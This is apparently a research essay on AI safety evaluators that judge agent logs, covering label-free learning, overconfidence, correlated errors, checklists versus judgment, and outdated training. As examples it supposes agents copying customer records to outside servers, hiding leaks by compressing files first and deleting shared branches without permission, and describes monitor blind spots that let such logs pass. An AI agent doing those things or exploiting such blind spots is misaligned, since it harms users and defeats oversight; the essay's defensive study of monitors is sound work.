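Learning is even harder outside the laboratory. *Behavioral Decision Theory* summarises Brehmer's explanation that people may not know that there is anything to learn, what it is, or whether they have learned it. An evaluator without outcome feedback has the same difficulties. If it passes every log in which an agent copies customer records to an outside server, it has no reason to check the next such log more closely.

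But Brehmer's conclusion is too pessimistic for simple tasks. The study with the correlation of 0.21 used a rule with curved relationships between the numbers and the line. When two cues were each related to the outcome by a straight line, participants passed 0.70 within 60 rounds, out of a maximum of 0.80.

Klayman's own 12 students also learned a more complicated task in about ten hours. They had to predict where a moving point would stop on a screen of geometric figures. Six cues mattered, and the students had to discover four of them, such as how close the point came to a figure. The pattern on each figure was easy to notice but irrelevant. In half-hour sessions, the students designed screens, watched what happened, and then made predictions on 16 new screens. Their predictions improved gradually. Written hints from six of the students suggest that the students improved mainly by finding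 new valid cues. In these hints, they rarely mentioned how much weight each cue deserved.

The study was small, and Klayman had no comparison group that could only watch. But all the students saw real outcomes, which showed them which of their ideas to keep. An evaluator without outcome feedback can also generate new cues, and a language model's training gives it a better start than the students had, but it can't test which of those cues are valid.

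### Why confidence rises anyway

People can be confident in their judgments without being accurate. According to the Davidson Institute, Kahneman and the other psychologists who assessed officer candidates met the officer school's staff once a month for feedback, and each time they learned that their ability to predict performance was negligible. They remained confident in their assessments anyway, which Kahneman called the illusion of validity.

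So the psychologists did get feedback, but it was about their assessments in general, while their confidence came from a vivid impression of each candidate. Developers could handle this better with an AI evaluator by replacing its stated confidence with its measured accuracy on similar logs, but they can't measure that accuracy without labels.

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) asked participants to predict students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They told participants that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that scores were highly correlated in one pair and not in the other. Participants were more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair, although the uncorrelated pair allows better predictions.

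The reason is that correlated tests largely repeat each other. If each test has a correlation *v* with grades, and the two tests have a correlation *r* with each other, the best combination of the two has a correlation with grades of

v · √(2 / (1 + r))

When each test's correlation with the outcome is *v* = 0.4, two uncorrelated tests combined have a correlation of 0.57 with it. Two tests that correlate 0.8 with each other reach only 0.42, barely more than one test alone. But correlated tests usually give similar scores, and people are more confident when the scores look consistent. For example, they predict a B average more confidently from two B grades than from an A and a C.

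An evaluator that retrieves its own past verdicts on similar logs has the same kind of evidence. Those verdicts are likely to agree with one another and with its first impression of the new log, whether or not that impression is right.

Reading more about a single case can also make people overconfident. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which the gap between participants' confidence and their accuracy grew as they read more of a case study. The same textbook reports experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff in which people were 65% to 70% confident but right only about half the time. In one, they judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, and 53% of their answers were correct.

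Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggested that one cause is people's tendency to give more weight to evidence for their chosen answer than to evidence against it. This may happen while they search their memory, or afterwards, when they review the evidence to decide how sure they are. An evaluator that stores a reason for each verdict but no objections to it would build up a memory with the same bias.

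Weather forecasters, the usual contrast, are known for good calibration. When they forecast a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. They soon learn whether it rained, whatever they predicted, and their forecasts don't affect the weather. Kahneman and Klein add that forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists tend to refuse requests for judgments outside their competence. The two researchers think people recognise the limits of their expertise better in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. An evaluator whose verdicts nobody checks gets no such feedback.

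### An evaluator that learns from its own reviews

*Becoming Experienced Judges* directly tests learning without labels in an AI evaluator. Jwa and colleagues call their method Learning While Evaluating. GPT-4.1 uses its general instruction to write criteria for choosing between two answers to a question about an image, and then applies them. After each choice, it compares its reasoning with the criteria, gives itself a score from 1 to 5, states whether it is confident or unsure, and writes one to three lessons. Every four cases, it revises the general instruction to include these lessons. If the instruction grows beyond 10,000 characters, the model condenses it to about half its length.

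The review is the weak point because the model checks its reasoning against criteria it wrote itself. The review may reveal that the model skipped a step or ignored some evidence, but it is less likely to reveal that the criteria were wrong, since a choice that carefully followed bad criteria could still earn a high score.

One test case shows how better criteria could help. Two answers described the same photograph of friends on a sofa in almost identical words, except that one also mentioned snacks on the table. Under a fixed instruction that listed "level of detail" among the things to consider, the model chose the answer with the snacks. Under a revised instruction, it chose the other answer, which the benchmark marks as correct, presumably because there are no snacks in the photograph. The model had the photograph both times, so the revised instruction could help without adding new facts,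 by giving the model a reason to check the extra detail.

Accuracy and consistency are percentages, and consistency is measured by swapping the positions of the two answers. Cost is the amount of text the model reads and writes, relative to the amount with the fixed instruction. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 cases, and Jwa and colleagues used 1,000 cases from Multimodal RewardBench.

| Method | VL accuracy | VL consistency | Multimodal accuracy | Multimodal consistency | Cost |
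|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 62.9 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 86.3 | 1.0 |
| Majority of five votes | 62.7 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 89.1 | 5.0 |
| Criteria for each case, nothing carried over | 66.1 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 86.5 | 2.5 |
| Learning While Evaluating | 74.5 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 84.6 | 10.9 |
| Selective version | 67.6 | 94.0 | 83.6 | 94.7 | 3.9 |

Safety is one of six domains in Multimodal RewardBench, but Jwa and colleagues don't report results for it separately. In both benchmarks, the evaluator chooses between two answers, whereas a safety evaluator usually has to judge a single log.

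### What the accumulated lessons added

Comparing the third and fourth rows of the table gives the best estimate of what experience contributed, because the model writes new criteria for every case in both. The lessons it carried over raised accuracy by 8.4 points on VL-RewardBench and lowered it by 1.6 points on Multimodal RewardBench.

The gain on VL-RewardBench is too large to be due to chance. Jwa and colleagues ran the cases in three random orders. Accuracy ranged from 71.3% to 77.6%, and even the worst order beat the version that carried nothing over between cases. The result also compares well with that of TextGrad, which used 20 labelled cases to improve its instruction before the test and reached 73.0%. The small loss on Multimodal RewardBench could be due to chance, but there is no sign that experience helped on that benchmark.

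Jwa and colleagues don't explain why the results on the two benchmarks differ so much. The model made more mistakes on VL-RewardBench at the start, so it had more room to improve. Many of those mistakes may also have been of one kind, such as rewarding details that aren't in the image, so that a single lesson could correct many verdicts.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of experience either. The revised instruction is more detailed than the starting one, and the model might have written an equally good one by revising it several times without seeing any cases. No baseline tests this. If such an instruction did as well, the 8.4 points would come from better instructions, not from anything the model learned by judging.

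The study also leaves unclear what happened to the model's confidence. Each review included the model's report of whether it was sure of its choice, but none of the study's performance measures covers calibration.

### Learning only from disagreements

The selective version uses inconsistency in place of feedback. The model first judges every case twice with the fixed instruction, with the order of the two answers swapped the second time. If it chooses the same answer both times, the program keeps that verdict. Only cases with differing verdicts go through the learning procedure. GPT-4.1 gave differing verdicts on 248 cases from VL-RewardBench and 137 from Multimodal RewardBench.

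Part of the rise in consistency follows from this design. The program keeps the verdicts that were already consistent, so consistency cannot fall below the original 80.1% and 86.3%. The remaining cases were all inconsistent, so the total rises if the model reaches a consistent verdict on any of them. It did so for about 70% of these cases on the first benchmark and 61% on the second.

If the program tossed a coin for each disagreement and recorded the result for both orders, consistency would be even higher, at 100%. Accuracy would be about 63% and 81%, much the same as with the fixed instruction.

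The real evidence of improvement is that the model's accuracy was better than chance. When the fixed instruction gives two conflicting verdicts, one of them must be right, so it is right about half the time on these cases. In one run, the selective version was right on 189 of the 248 (76%) and 92 of the 137 (67%). Some of this gain came from writing criteria for each case, which beat the fixed instruction by a smaller margin even when the model carried nothing over from earlier cases.

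The cases that the selective version skips are the greater problem. On VL-RewardBench, 340 of the 999 consistent verdicts were wrong, as were 117 of 863 on Multimodal RewardBench. Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect these "consistent but wrong" cases without labels. Because the selective version never revisits them, its accuracy could not exceed 72.7% on the first benchmark or 88.3% on the second, even if it resolved every disagreement correctly. The full version exceeded the 72.7% limit on VL-RewardBench because it could revise any verdict.

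When the full version ran on the consistent cases alone, the number of correct verdicts rose from 659 to 733 on VL-RewardBench but fell from 746 to 730 on Multimodal RewardBench. Without labels, the program could not detect that it was helping on the first benchmark and probably doing slight harm on the second.

Other models show the same gap between consistency and accuracy. With the selective version, Gemini 2.5 Pro became more consistent by 6.7 and 4.4 points but more accurate by only 1.4 and 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to gain far more, with accuracy on VL-RewardBench rising from 47.3% to 70.3%. But its starting score was below chance, and too low to fit its consistency figures if all its verdicts had been valid. The model probably often failed to give a verdict in the required format, so some of its gain may have come from fixing that.

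Swapping the order of the answers is a good test for position bias, but it cannot reveal a bias towards longer answers, because the longer answer stays longer in either position. A safety evaluator that reads one log at a time would need a different test, such as rewording its instructions or changing the order of the retrieved precedents. Each test would still catch only the mistakes that depend on what it changes.

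### Independent errors and shared errors

Whether unchecked verdicts are worth storing depends largely on how their errors are related. Suppose an evaluator is right on 80% of logs and retrieves five of its own past verdicts, on logs that all have the same correct verdict as the new one. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 · 0.8⁴ · 0.2 + 10 · 0.8³ · 0.2² = 0.942

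The evaluator could therefore be right 94% of the time without any labels, by following the majority. In the earlier calculation, a single unchecked precedent gave the right verdict 86% of the time, less often than the evaluator did alone. If their errors were independent, the majority of five such precedents would be right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose the evaluator has a blind spot, such as never recognising a data leak when the agent has compressed the file first. All five stored verdicts on such logs are then wrong, so the majority is wrong too. The table shows what happens as the blind spot covers more of the logs, when each verdict is still right 80% of the time overall and errors outside the blind spot are independent.

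| Share of logs in the blind spot | Majority is right | All five agree | Right when all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 33% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 92% | 45% | 89% |
| 10% | 89% | 60% | 83% |
| 20% | 80% | 100% | 80% |

The majority loses its advantage gradually, but unanimous agreement becomes both much less trustworthy and more common as soon as there is any blind spot. In the last row, the evaluator's verdicts always agree, so a company that looked only at consistency would think it perfect. If the evaluator treated five matching precedents as independent evidence, it would be almost certain of verdicts that are wrong one time in five.

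The results from Jwa and colleagues suggest that one model's errors are far from independent. If they were independent, the majority of five votes should have been right on about 73% of the VL-RewardBench cases and 95% of the Multimodal RewardBench cases. The actual figures were 62.7% and 82.8%, almost no better than a single vote. But those five votes were all on the same case. Verdicts on five different logs might share fewer errors, unless the logs resemble each other in the feature that misleads the evaluator, which is more likely when they are retrieved by similarity.

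Shared errors also defeat an obvious way of measuring accuracy without labels. If two verdicts on a yes-or-no question are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, they agree with probability *a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)². A company that knows how often its evaluator agrees with itself could solve this for *p*:

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

On VL-RewardBench the two orders agreed in 80.1% of cases, which gives an estimated accuracy of 89%, but the true accuracy was 63%. On Multimodal RewardBench the estimate was 93% and the true accuracy was about 81%. The estimate was further off on VL-RewardBench, where the model was less accurate and a company would most need a warning.

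Memory can also make otherwise independent verdicts depend on one another. If the evaluator reads five precedents before judging a sixth log, its verdict on that log partly repeats the earlier verdicts. If the program stores the result as a sixth vote, it counts the same evidence again. The program could avoid this by having the evaluator judge each log without precedents first, and storing only that verdict. The votes would then not influence one another, though they could still share errors that come from the model itself.

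### The case for learning without labels

The best argument for learning without labels is that a model may already be capable of checks it doesn't make. GPT-4.1 was always able to check the photograph for snacks. A safety evaluator may be able to explain why permission to delete local branches doesn't cover shared ones, yet fail to check which kind the user meant. After seeing a few logs, it could start making this check routinely, without a reviewer telling it the correct verdict.

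This works only if the model can recognise a better criterion when it thinks of one. Weaker models may fail at this. When Jwa and colleagues tried their method on the open model Qwen3-VL-235B, the model often could not write usable criteria. The lesson must also apply to many later cases without making correct verdicts wrong. The results on Multimodal RewardBench suggest that even a capable model's lessons can fail to do so.

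Reflection cannot supply facts that the model never had. An evaluator can't work out from its own verdicts whether a company treats investment figures as confidential, or whether the company wants the Strict or the Lenient standard. It may still settle on an answer and apply it more and more consistently.

The case for storing bare verdicts is much weaker than the case for refining criteria. Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, and none benefited from storing all its unchecked outputs.

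A second reviewer can help if its errors differ from the evaluator's. Membrane's reviewer, a model from a different family, gave feedback almost as useful as the true labels on one benchmark of clear cases. Independence also requires hiding the first verdict, because a reviewer that sees it may be drawn towards it. *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006) compared people who made their own estimates before seeing an adviser's with people who saw the adviser's estimate first. Agreement from the second group is weaker evidence that the adviser was right. A program can easily withhold the first verdict, its reasons and the memory behind it from an AI reviewer.

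Models from different families may still share blind spots, for example because they learned from much of the same text. A few labels can rule this out, which more agreement among the models cannot do. Suppose a person checks 50 unanimous verdicts from five reviewers. If the reviewers share a blind spot that covers 5% of logs, as in the second row of the table, the person should find five or six mistakes. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the person will probably find none.

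## Judgment against a fixed formula

An evaluator may also make fewer errors if it has less to decide. Usually a language model reads a log, works out what happened and chooses a verdict. Developers could instead have the model answer ten questions about the log, then use a fixed formula to turn the answers into a verdict, for example by adding them up and flagging any log whose total passes a threshold.

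Psychologists have compared these two approaches in people for almost a century. In clinical prediction, a person combines the facts of a case by judgment. In statistical prediction, also called actuarial or mechanical prediction, an equation, a table or a simple count combines them, so the same facts always give the same result. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first comparison to a 1928 study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each offender's favour. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases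 undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every one.

### Collecting facts and combining them

Clinical and statistical prediction differ only in how they combine the facts. A formula can use test results or somebody's impressions. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 scale for predicting how schizophrenia patients would respond to electroshock therapy. It had 30 items, some as vague as whether a patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic", and its designer chose the weights by judgment after reading earlier studies. The scale still predicted the right outcome, out of five categories, for about 81% of 343 patients, compared with 45% for the psychiatric staff.

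Experts can also notice the right facts and combine them badly. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), describes a study in which doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to the recorded features did predict survival.

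An AI evaluator first collects the facts from a log, such as whether the agent deleted a shared branch, which can take careful reading. It then combines the facts, deciding whether that deletion, a vague request from the user and an honest report from the agent together make the log unsafe. A developer can leave the first task to the model and use a formula for the second.

### Results from 136 studies

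The psychologist Paul Meehl began a long controversy with a 1954 book that reviewed about 20 comparisons between clinicians' predictions and a formula's. By Grove and Meehl's account, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them. In one early study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students using test scores, personality and interest questionnaires, an eight-page form and an interview. A formula that used only an aptitude test and school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

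Grove and colleagues later collected 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour, from medical diagnosis to parole violations. They published the full analysis in 2000, and Grove and Meehl summarise it. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the clinicians in 8, while the other 64 showed little difference. A clear difference meant, for example, that one method was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. No study gave the formula more information than the clinicians, and most gave it less.

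The eight studies in which clinicians did better than the formula had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better, but they attribute the eight results to chance and to the clinicians having more information than the formula.

They also think ties should count in favour of formulas, which usually cost less than clinicians. This argument is weaker for AI evaluators, because a language model would still have to read every log to supply the facts. Even so, in the fields these studies cover, a formula was rarely worse at combining facts and was clearly better about half the time.

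The clinicians' experience made little or no difference to how they compared with the formula. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) measured the effect of experience directly by combining 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians. Those with more training or practice were more accurate, but by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy is normally distributed, a randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group would be more accurate than one from the less experienced group about 53% of the time.

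### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, showed that a formula can improve on a judge even when a developer has no recorded outcomes to fit it to. In his study, 29 clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Each patient already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis.

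For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced the psychologist's own ratings, without using the diagnoses. Yet in 25 of the 29 cases, the weighted sum predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist had, and in the other four it was worse by 0.01 at most. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still predicted better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

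| Method | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum of the 11 scores | 0.46 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

The lens model equation shows how a formula that copies a judge can outperform the judge. The judge in the earlier example, with G = 0.9, Re = 0.8, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0, had an achievement of 0.50. A weighted sum that copies this judge has the same G but applies its weights consistently, so Rs rises to 1 and achievement to 0.72.

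Goldberg's psychologists gained far less, partly because their C was above zero. He derived the gain from replacing a judge with a model as

gain = G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The first term is the benefit of perfect consistency. The second is the loss from dropping anything valid in the judge's ratings that a weighted sum can't reproduce, such as a correct sense that one score changes the meaning of another. For the typical psychologist, the benefit was about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05, for a net gain of about 0.03.

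Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling a typical one, and replacing the average with a model of it made the results slightly worse. The average was already much more consistent than a single psychologist, so modelling it improved consistency less. It also had a higher C (0.13 instead of 0.08), which means the model left out more valid judgment. Goldberg suggests that pooling judges may generally be the more powerful technique, although it requires every judge to read every case.

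The result has held up in other settings. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies and found that models were more accurate than the judges they copied, with no clear sign that the gain was smaller for experts than for novices. Across 39 results from medicine, business, education and psychology, the model did better in 28, the judge did better in 10, and they tied in 1. The median gain in correlation was only 0.04. The analysis left out studies in which judges received feedback, so its findings are most relevant to evaluators that never learn whether they were right.

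A model of a judge's ratings also reproduces the judge's mistakes about which facts matter. Kaufmann and Wittmann's list includes the study of Hodgkin's disease, where models of the pathologists' severity ratings predicted survival no better than the ratings themselves. The formula that did predict survival used weights derived from what happened to the patients.

### Equal weights

Goldberg's psychologists might have known how much weight each score deserved but applied that knowledge inconsistently. To test this, Dawes and a colleague replaced the judges' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each cue, such as whether a higher score made psychosis more likely. They averaged the results of 10,000 such formulas for each task, and also tried weighting every cue equally. The table shows correlations with the true outcome.

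| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

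Random weights did as well as the models of the judges, or slightly better. The judges evidently knew which way each cue pointed, but their weights added little beyond that. Equal weights did better still, and on three of the four tasks they beat weights fitted to real outcomes.

Equal weights can do so well because formulas that use the same cues, with weights of the same sign, usually rank cases in a similar order. Suppose one formula counts X twice as heavily as Y, and another counts Y twice as heavily as X. If X and Y are unrelated and vary equally, the two totals still correlate at 0.80.

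Fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample. Dawes says they need 15 to 20 cases per cue before they do better than equal weights on new cases. They did better on the task with 78 patients per cue, but not on the student grades, which had nine students per cue.

The last row of the table probably makes the judges look worse than they were. They were an admissions committee, and only students it had admitted were rated later. This excludes most of the applicants the committee rated poorly, which lowers the correlation between its ratings and later success. The correlation of 0.19 is also based on only 23 students.

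In the meta-analysis that Grove and Meehl report, unweighted sums of raw scores did less well than fitted weights, perhaps partly because the scores were raw. Dawes put all cues on a common scale before adding them, since otherwise the cue with the largest numbers dominates the total. If a developer added the number of deleted files to a set of yes-or-no answers, for example, 10,000 deletions in a single log would outweigh all the answers.

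Rescaling can even reverse a result. In one study that Dawes describes, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. In the first analysis, 77% of the officers beat the models of their judgments. Goldberg then corrected for the ratios' very uneven distributions and reanalysed the data, and 72% of the models beat the officers.

The choice of cues matters more than their exact weights. Goldberg also tested a formula that added three of the 11 questionnaire scores, subtracted two and ignored the rest. It reached 0.44, close to the 0.46 of the best weighted sum and better than any of the 29 psychologists. A formula that weighted all 11 scores equally reached only 0.34. Dawes likewise concludes that the skill lies in choosing the right cues, and that simply adding them is then enough.

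### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for sometimes overruling a formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but an observer learns that he has broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, because they are too rare to appear in the data, but anyone can see that the man will stay at home.

AI agents' logs contain exceptions of this kind. A log might show an agent wiping a database, which any sensible formula would flag, but also a message from the user explaining that the database is a copy made for this exercise. A language model can understand this message without having seen a similar case. A formula may also miss something harmful that an agent does because no question on the checklist covers it.

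Advocates of formulas accept that such cases exist but doubt that judges can tell them apart from cases that merely look exceptional. In most of the 136 studies, clinicians had information the formula lacked, which gave them a chance to spot real exceptions, but they were clearly more accurate than the formula in only eight. This evidence is indirect because the studies compared complete sets of predictions, not decisions to overrule a formula. Clinicians may have recognised some real exceptions but lost the benefit by judging other cases inconsistently.

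A clearer reason for caution is that reversing a formula's yes-or-no verdict corrects a mistake if the formula was wrong but creates one if it was right. Reversals therefore reduce mistakes only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the evaluator picks. If the formula is right on 90% of all logs, the evaluator has to find cases where the formula is more than five times as likely to be wrong as usual. If the formula is right on 97%, it has to be nearly 17 times as likely to be wrong in those cases.

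The calculation changes when misses are worse than false alarms. If one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, it is worth flagging a log the formula passed whenever the chance that the log is harmful exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. Clearing a log the formula flagged requires more than about a 91% chance that it is harmless. A developer with these priorities could let the evaluator add flags freely but require strong evidence, or a person's approval, before it removes one.

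People also remember exceptions better than ordinary cases. Dawes mentions the habit of answering statistics with a story about someone who defied them, and cites research in which single instances influenced people more than summaries of many cases. He recalls a hospital that stopped using Goldberg's formula for psychosis because it made obvious errors, although no clinician was known to do better. An AI evaluator with a memory could make the same mistake if it overruled a usually correct formula because of one vivid exception it had stored.

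An exception no longer needs judgment once it starts to recur, because the developer can add it to the formula. For example, if users often test agents on copies of databases, the formula can include a question about whether the data was a copy. The case for overruling the formula is strongest when an event is new or too rare for anyone to have planned for.

### Free verdicts and checklists

Although a language model runs on a computer, its free verdicts are in some ways closer to clinical judgment than to statistical prediction. Grove and Meehl count a computer program as mechanical if it gives precisely reproducible results. A model can meet this definition if a developer removes the randomness from its output and keeps its instructions fixed. But once it has a growing memory, it may give the same log a different verdict next month. Even without a memory, the weight it gives to a fact can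 depend on the wording and order of everything else in the prompt.

The results from human judges may still not fully apply to AI evaluators. Much of a formula's advantage over people comes from its consistency, and Kahneman and Klein consider noise in the psychologists' judgments the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's result. If random variation harmed AI evaluators as much, repeated sampling should make them more accurate. But in the experiment by Jwa and colleagues, the majority of five votes from GPT-4.1 was hardly more accurate than a single verdict. Most of the model's mistakes were evidently systematic, and a formula that imitated its verdicts would have repeated them.

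Goldberg's pooled ratings came from 29 people, so they could cancel out individual biases as well as noise. Five samples from one model are more like five opinions from the same psychologist. Pooling verdicts from several models that make different mistakes would be a closer equivalent.

Replacing an evaluator with a simple formula that copies its verdicts could even lower achievement substantially. The evaluator in an earlier example had G = 0.9, Re = 0.3, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0.5. Most of its achievement of 0.53 came from understanding things that a weighted sum of the listed cues could not represent. A weighted sum fitted to its verdicts would have an achievement of only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

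How much a formula loses depends on what the checklist asks. Suppose it has four separate questions: whether the agent deleted local branches, whether it deleted shared ones, whether the user permitted the first and whether the user permitted the second. Consider four logs, each with one deletion and one permission:

| Agent deleted | User permitted | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Local branches | Local branches | Safe |
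| Shared branches | Shared branches | Safe |
| Local branches | Shared branches | Unsafe |
| Shared branches | Local branches | Unsafe |

No set of weights can separate the safe logs from the unsafe ones. Each of the four facts appears once among the safe logs and once among the unsafe ones, so the two pairs have the same total score whatever the weights are. If both unsafe logs scored above a threshold and both safe logs scored below it, the unsafe pair would have a higher total.

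The developer can avoid the problem by asking one better question: did the agent delete anything without the user's permission? The language model then checks each deletion against the user's permissions, which takes judgment, and the formula receives a cue with a clear direction. Dawes divides the work between people and formulas in the same way, because he thinks people are good at choosing and coding cues but bad at combining them.

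Weighted sums fail mainly when one cue reverses what another means, so not every interaction between cues needs this treatment. In another experiment that Dawes reports, people estimated the value of ellipses that varied in size, shape and greyness. The true value depended on the products of these features, but each feature always pushed it upwards. An equally weighted sum of the features correlated 0.97 with the true value, compared with 0.84 for people's estimates, even though they had seen the right answer after every trial.

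Someone has to choose the threshold that turns a checklist score into a verdict. Critics of Dawes objected that correlations ignore the fact that some errors are worse than others. He replied that most social decisions involve choosing the best of several options, for which a good ranking is enough. That reply works for graduate admissions but not for a guard, which has to allow or block each action as it comes. A developer who uses a formula must therefore decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one miss. When a model gives a verdict without a formula, the same trade-off depends on how it happens to interpret its instructions.

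The weights can also express values, which evidence about logs can't settle. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use, in which each side argued for a particular bullet and had ballistics experts in support. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked the experts only to rate each bullet against those goals. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the goals, so the researchers suggested equal weights. The city adopted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the existing one and less likely to cause injury. A company divided between strict and lenient standards could likewise debate the weights and the threshold openly, and leave the evaluator to establish what the agent did.

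In an experiment by Jwa and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was somewhat more accurate when it wrote criteria before judging, even when it carried nothing over between cases. But the criteria changed from case to case, and the model still used its own judgment to combine them. To test whether a formula would do better, a developer could give the same checklist answers to both the formula and the model, then compare each one's verdicts on new logs against checked labels.

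### What experience should change

In an evaluator built this way, past cases could change the checklist questions, the weights or the final verdict. Each kind of change needs a different amount of reliable feedback.

New questions need the fewest labels. Suppose a reviewer finds that the evaluator missed a data leak because the agent had compressed the file first. From that one log, the reviewer can propose asking whether the agent changed a file's format before sending it out, then use further labels to test whether the question separates harmful logs from harmless ones. A bad question would affect every later verdict, as a bad stored rule does, but an engineer can review ten questions far more easily than hundreds of stored cases.

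AgentAuditor's results are consistent with this use of experience, since most of Gemini's gain came from the explanations stored with past cases. Like a new checklist question, an explanation can point out which facts in a log matter. But AgentAuditor gave its explanations to a model that was free to reach its own verdict, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with a checklist.

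Changing the weights takes many more labels. By Dawes's rule, a checklist of ten questions would need 150 to 200 labelled logs before fitted weights could be expected to beat equal ones. Even that is probably too few when harm is rare. If 5% of logs are harmful, 200 logs contain only ten harmful ones from which to estimate ten weights. A developer could begin with equal weights, which need labels only to set the threshold and confirm each question's direction.

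Once there are enough labels, random labeling mistakes do less harm to weights than to stored cases. Suppose reviewers mislabel 20% of logs, and their mistakes are unrelated to the checklist answers. In a least-squares regression, every weight then shrinks on average to 60% of its correct size. Because the weights all shrink in proportion, the formula still ranks the logs in the same order, apart from the extra noise, and the developer can adjust the threshold. By contrast, reversing a quarter of AgentAuditor's stored labels removed more than three-quarters of its gain.

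This protection disappears when the mistakes follow a pattern. If reviewers tend to mark a log as unsafe whenever a branch has "production" in its name, the formula will give too much weight to a question about branch names, however many logs they label. Reviewing only flagged logs also distorts the weights. Most of these logs share the features that caused the flag, so it is hard to tell from the labels how much those features matter.

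A stored mistake has its most direct effect at the final verdict, where a single retrieved case can reverse the outcome for a new log. Retrieving cases at this stage is also the only way experience can help with an exception too rare to ever justify its own question. A developer could therefore keep such exceptions in a separate memory, store only those whose labels a person has checked, and retrieve them after the formula has produced its score. If misses are the greater danger, a retrieved case should be able to add a flag more easily than remove one.

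## When the cases change or the evaluator ignores its memory

An evaluator's memory may not improve its verdicts even if every label in it is correct. The labels may come from agents, tools or rules that have since changed, or the model may read a relevant precedent and give the verdict it would have given without it.

### Judges trained on weaker models' answers

Companies keep replacing the models behind their agents, so an evaluator's past cases tend to come from weaker agents than the ones it now judges. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how this change affects judges whose experience is stored in their weights. Each judge saw a question and two answers from the same model, one correct and one wrong, and had to pick the correct one regardless of their order. Most of the analysis uses olympiad-style maths problems. A weaker group of models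 solved 17% to 26% of these, and a stronger, newer group solved 42% to 50%.

Singh and colleagues trained three open models, each by three methods, on pairs of answers from either weak or strong models. All nine judges trained on weak models' answers were less accurate on strong models' answers. Unfamiliarity must explain part of this drop, because eight of the nine judges trained on strong models' answers were also less accurate on weak models' answers. Subtler mistakes by strong models would not explain that second result.

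Retraining on strong answers made every judge better at judging them. Judges trained only to imitate correct verdicts gained little, while those trained to prefer correct verdicts over incorrect ones gained more, up to 7.6 percentage points for the largest model. That model's original drop must have been smaller than this, because the retrained judge was at least as good as the old one on weak answers and did even better on strong answers than on weak ones. The old judge was therefore still useful, though out of date. For two of the three models, developers didn't need to start from scratch, because a short period of extra training on strong answers gave nearly the full benefit.

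Nearly every judge was also less accurate on questions it had not seen in training than on new answers to questions it had seen. A judge that has seen a question with the right verdict may have learned the answer to that question, which does not help it with other questions.

### Whether stored cases age in the same way

Retraining changes how a judge treats every case, so outdated training can affect verdicts on cases unlike any it learned from. A stored case has an effect only when the program retrieves it, and the model behind the evaluator keeps the skill it already had. A company can also move its memory to a newer model, whereas it would have to retrain that model from the beginning. For these reasons, outdated stored cases should do less harm than outdated training, although many would become useless.

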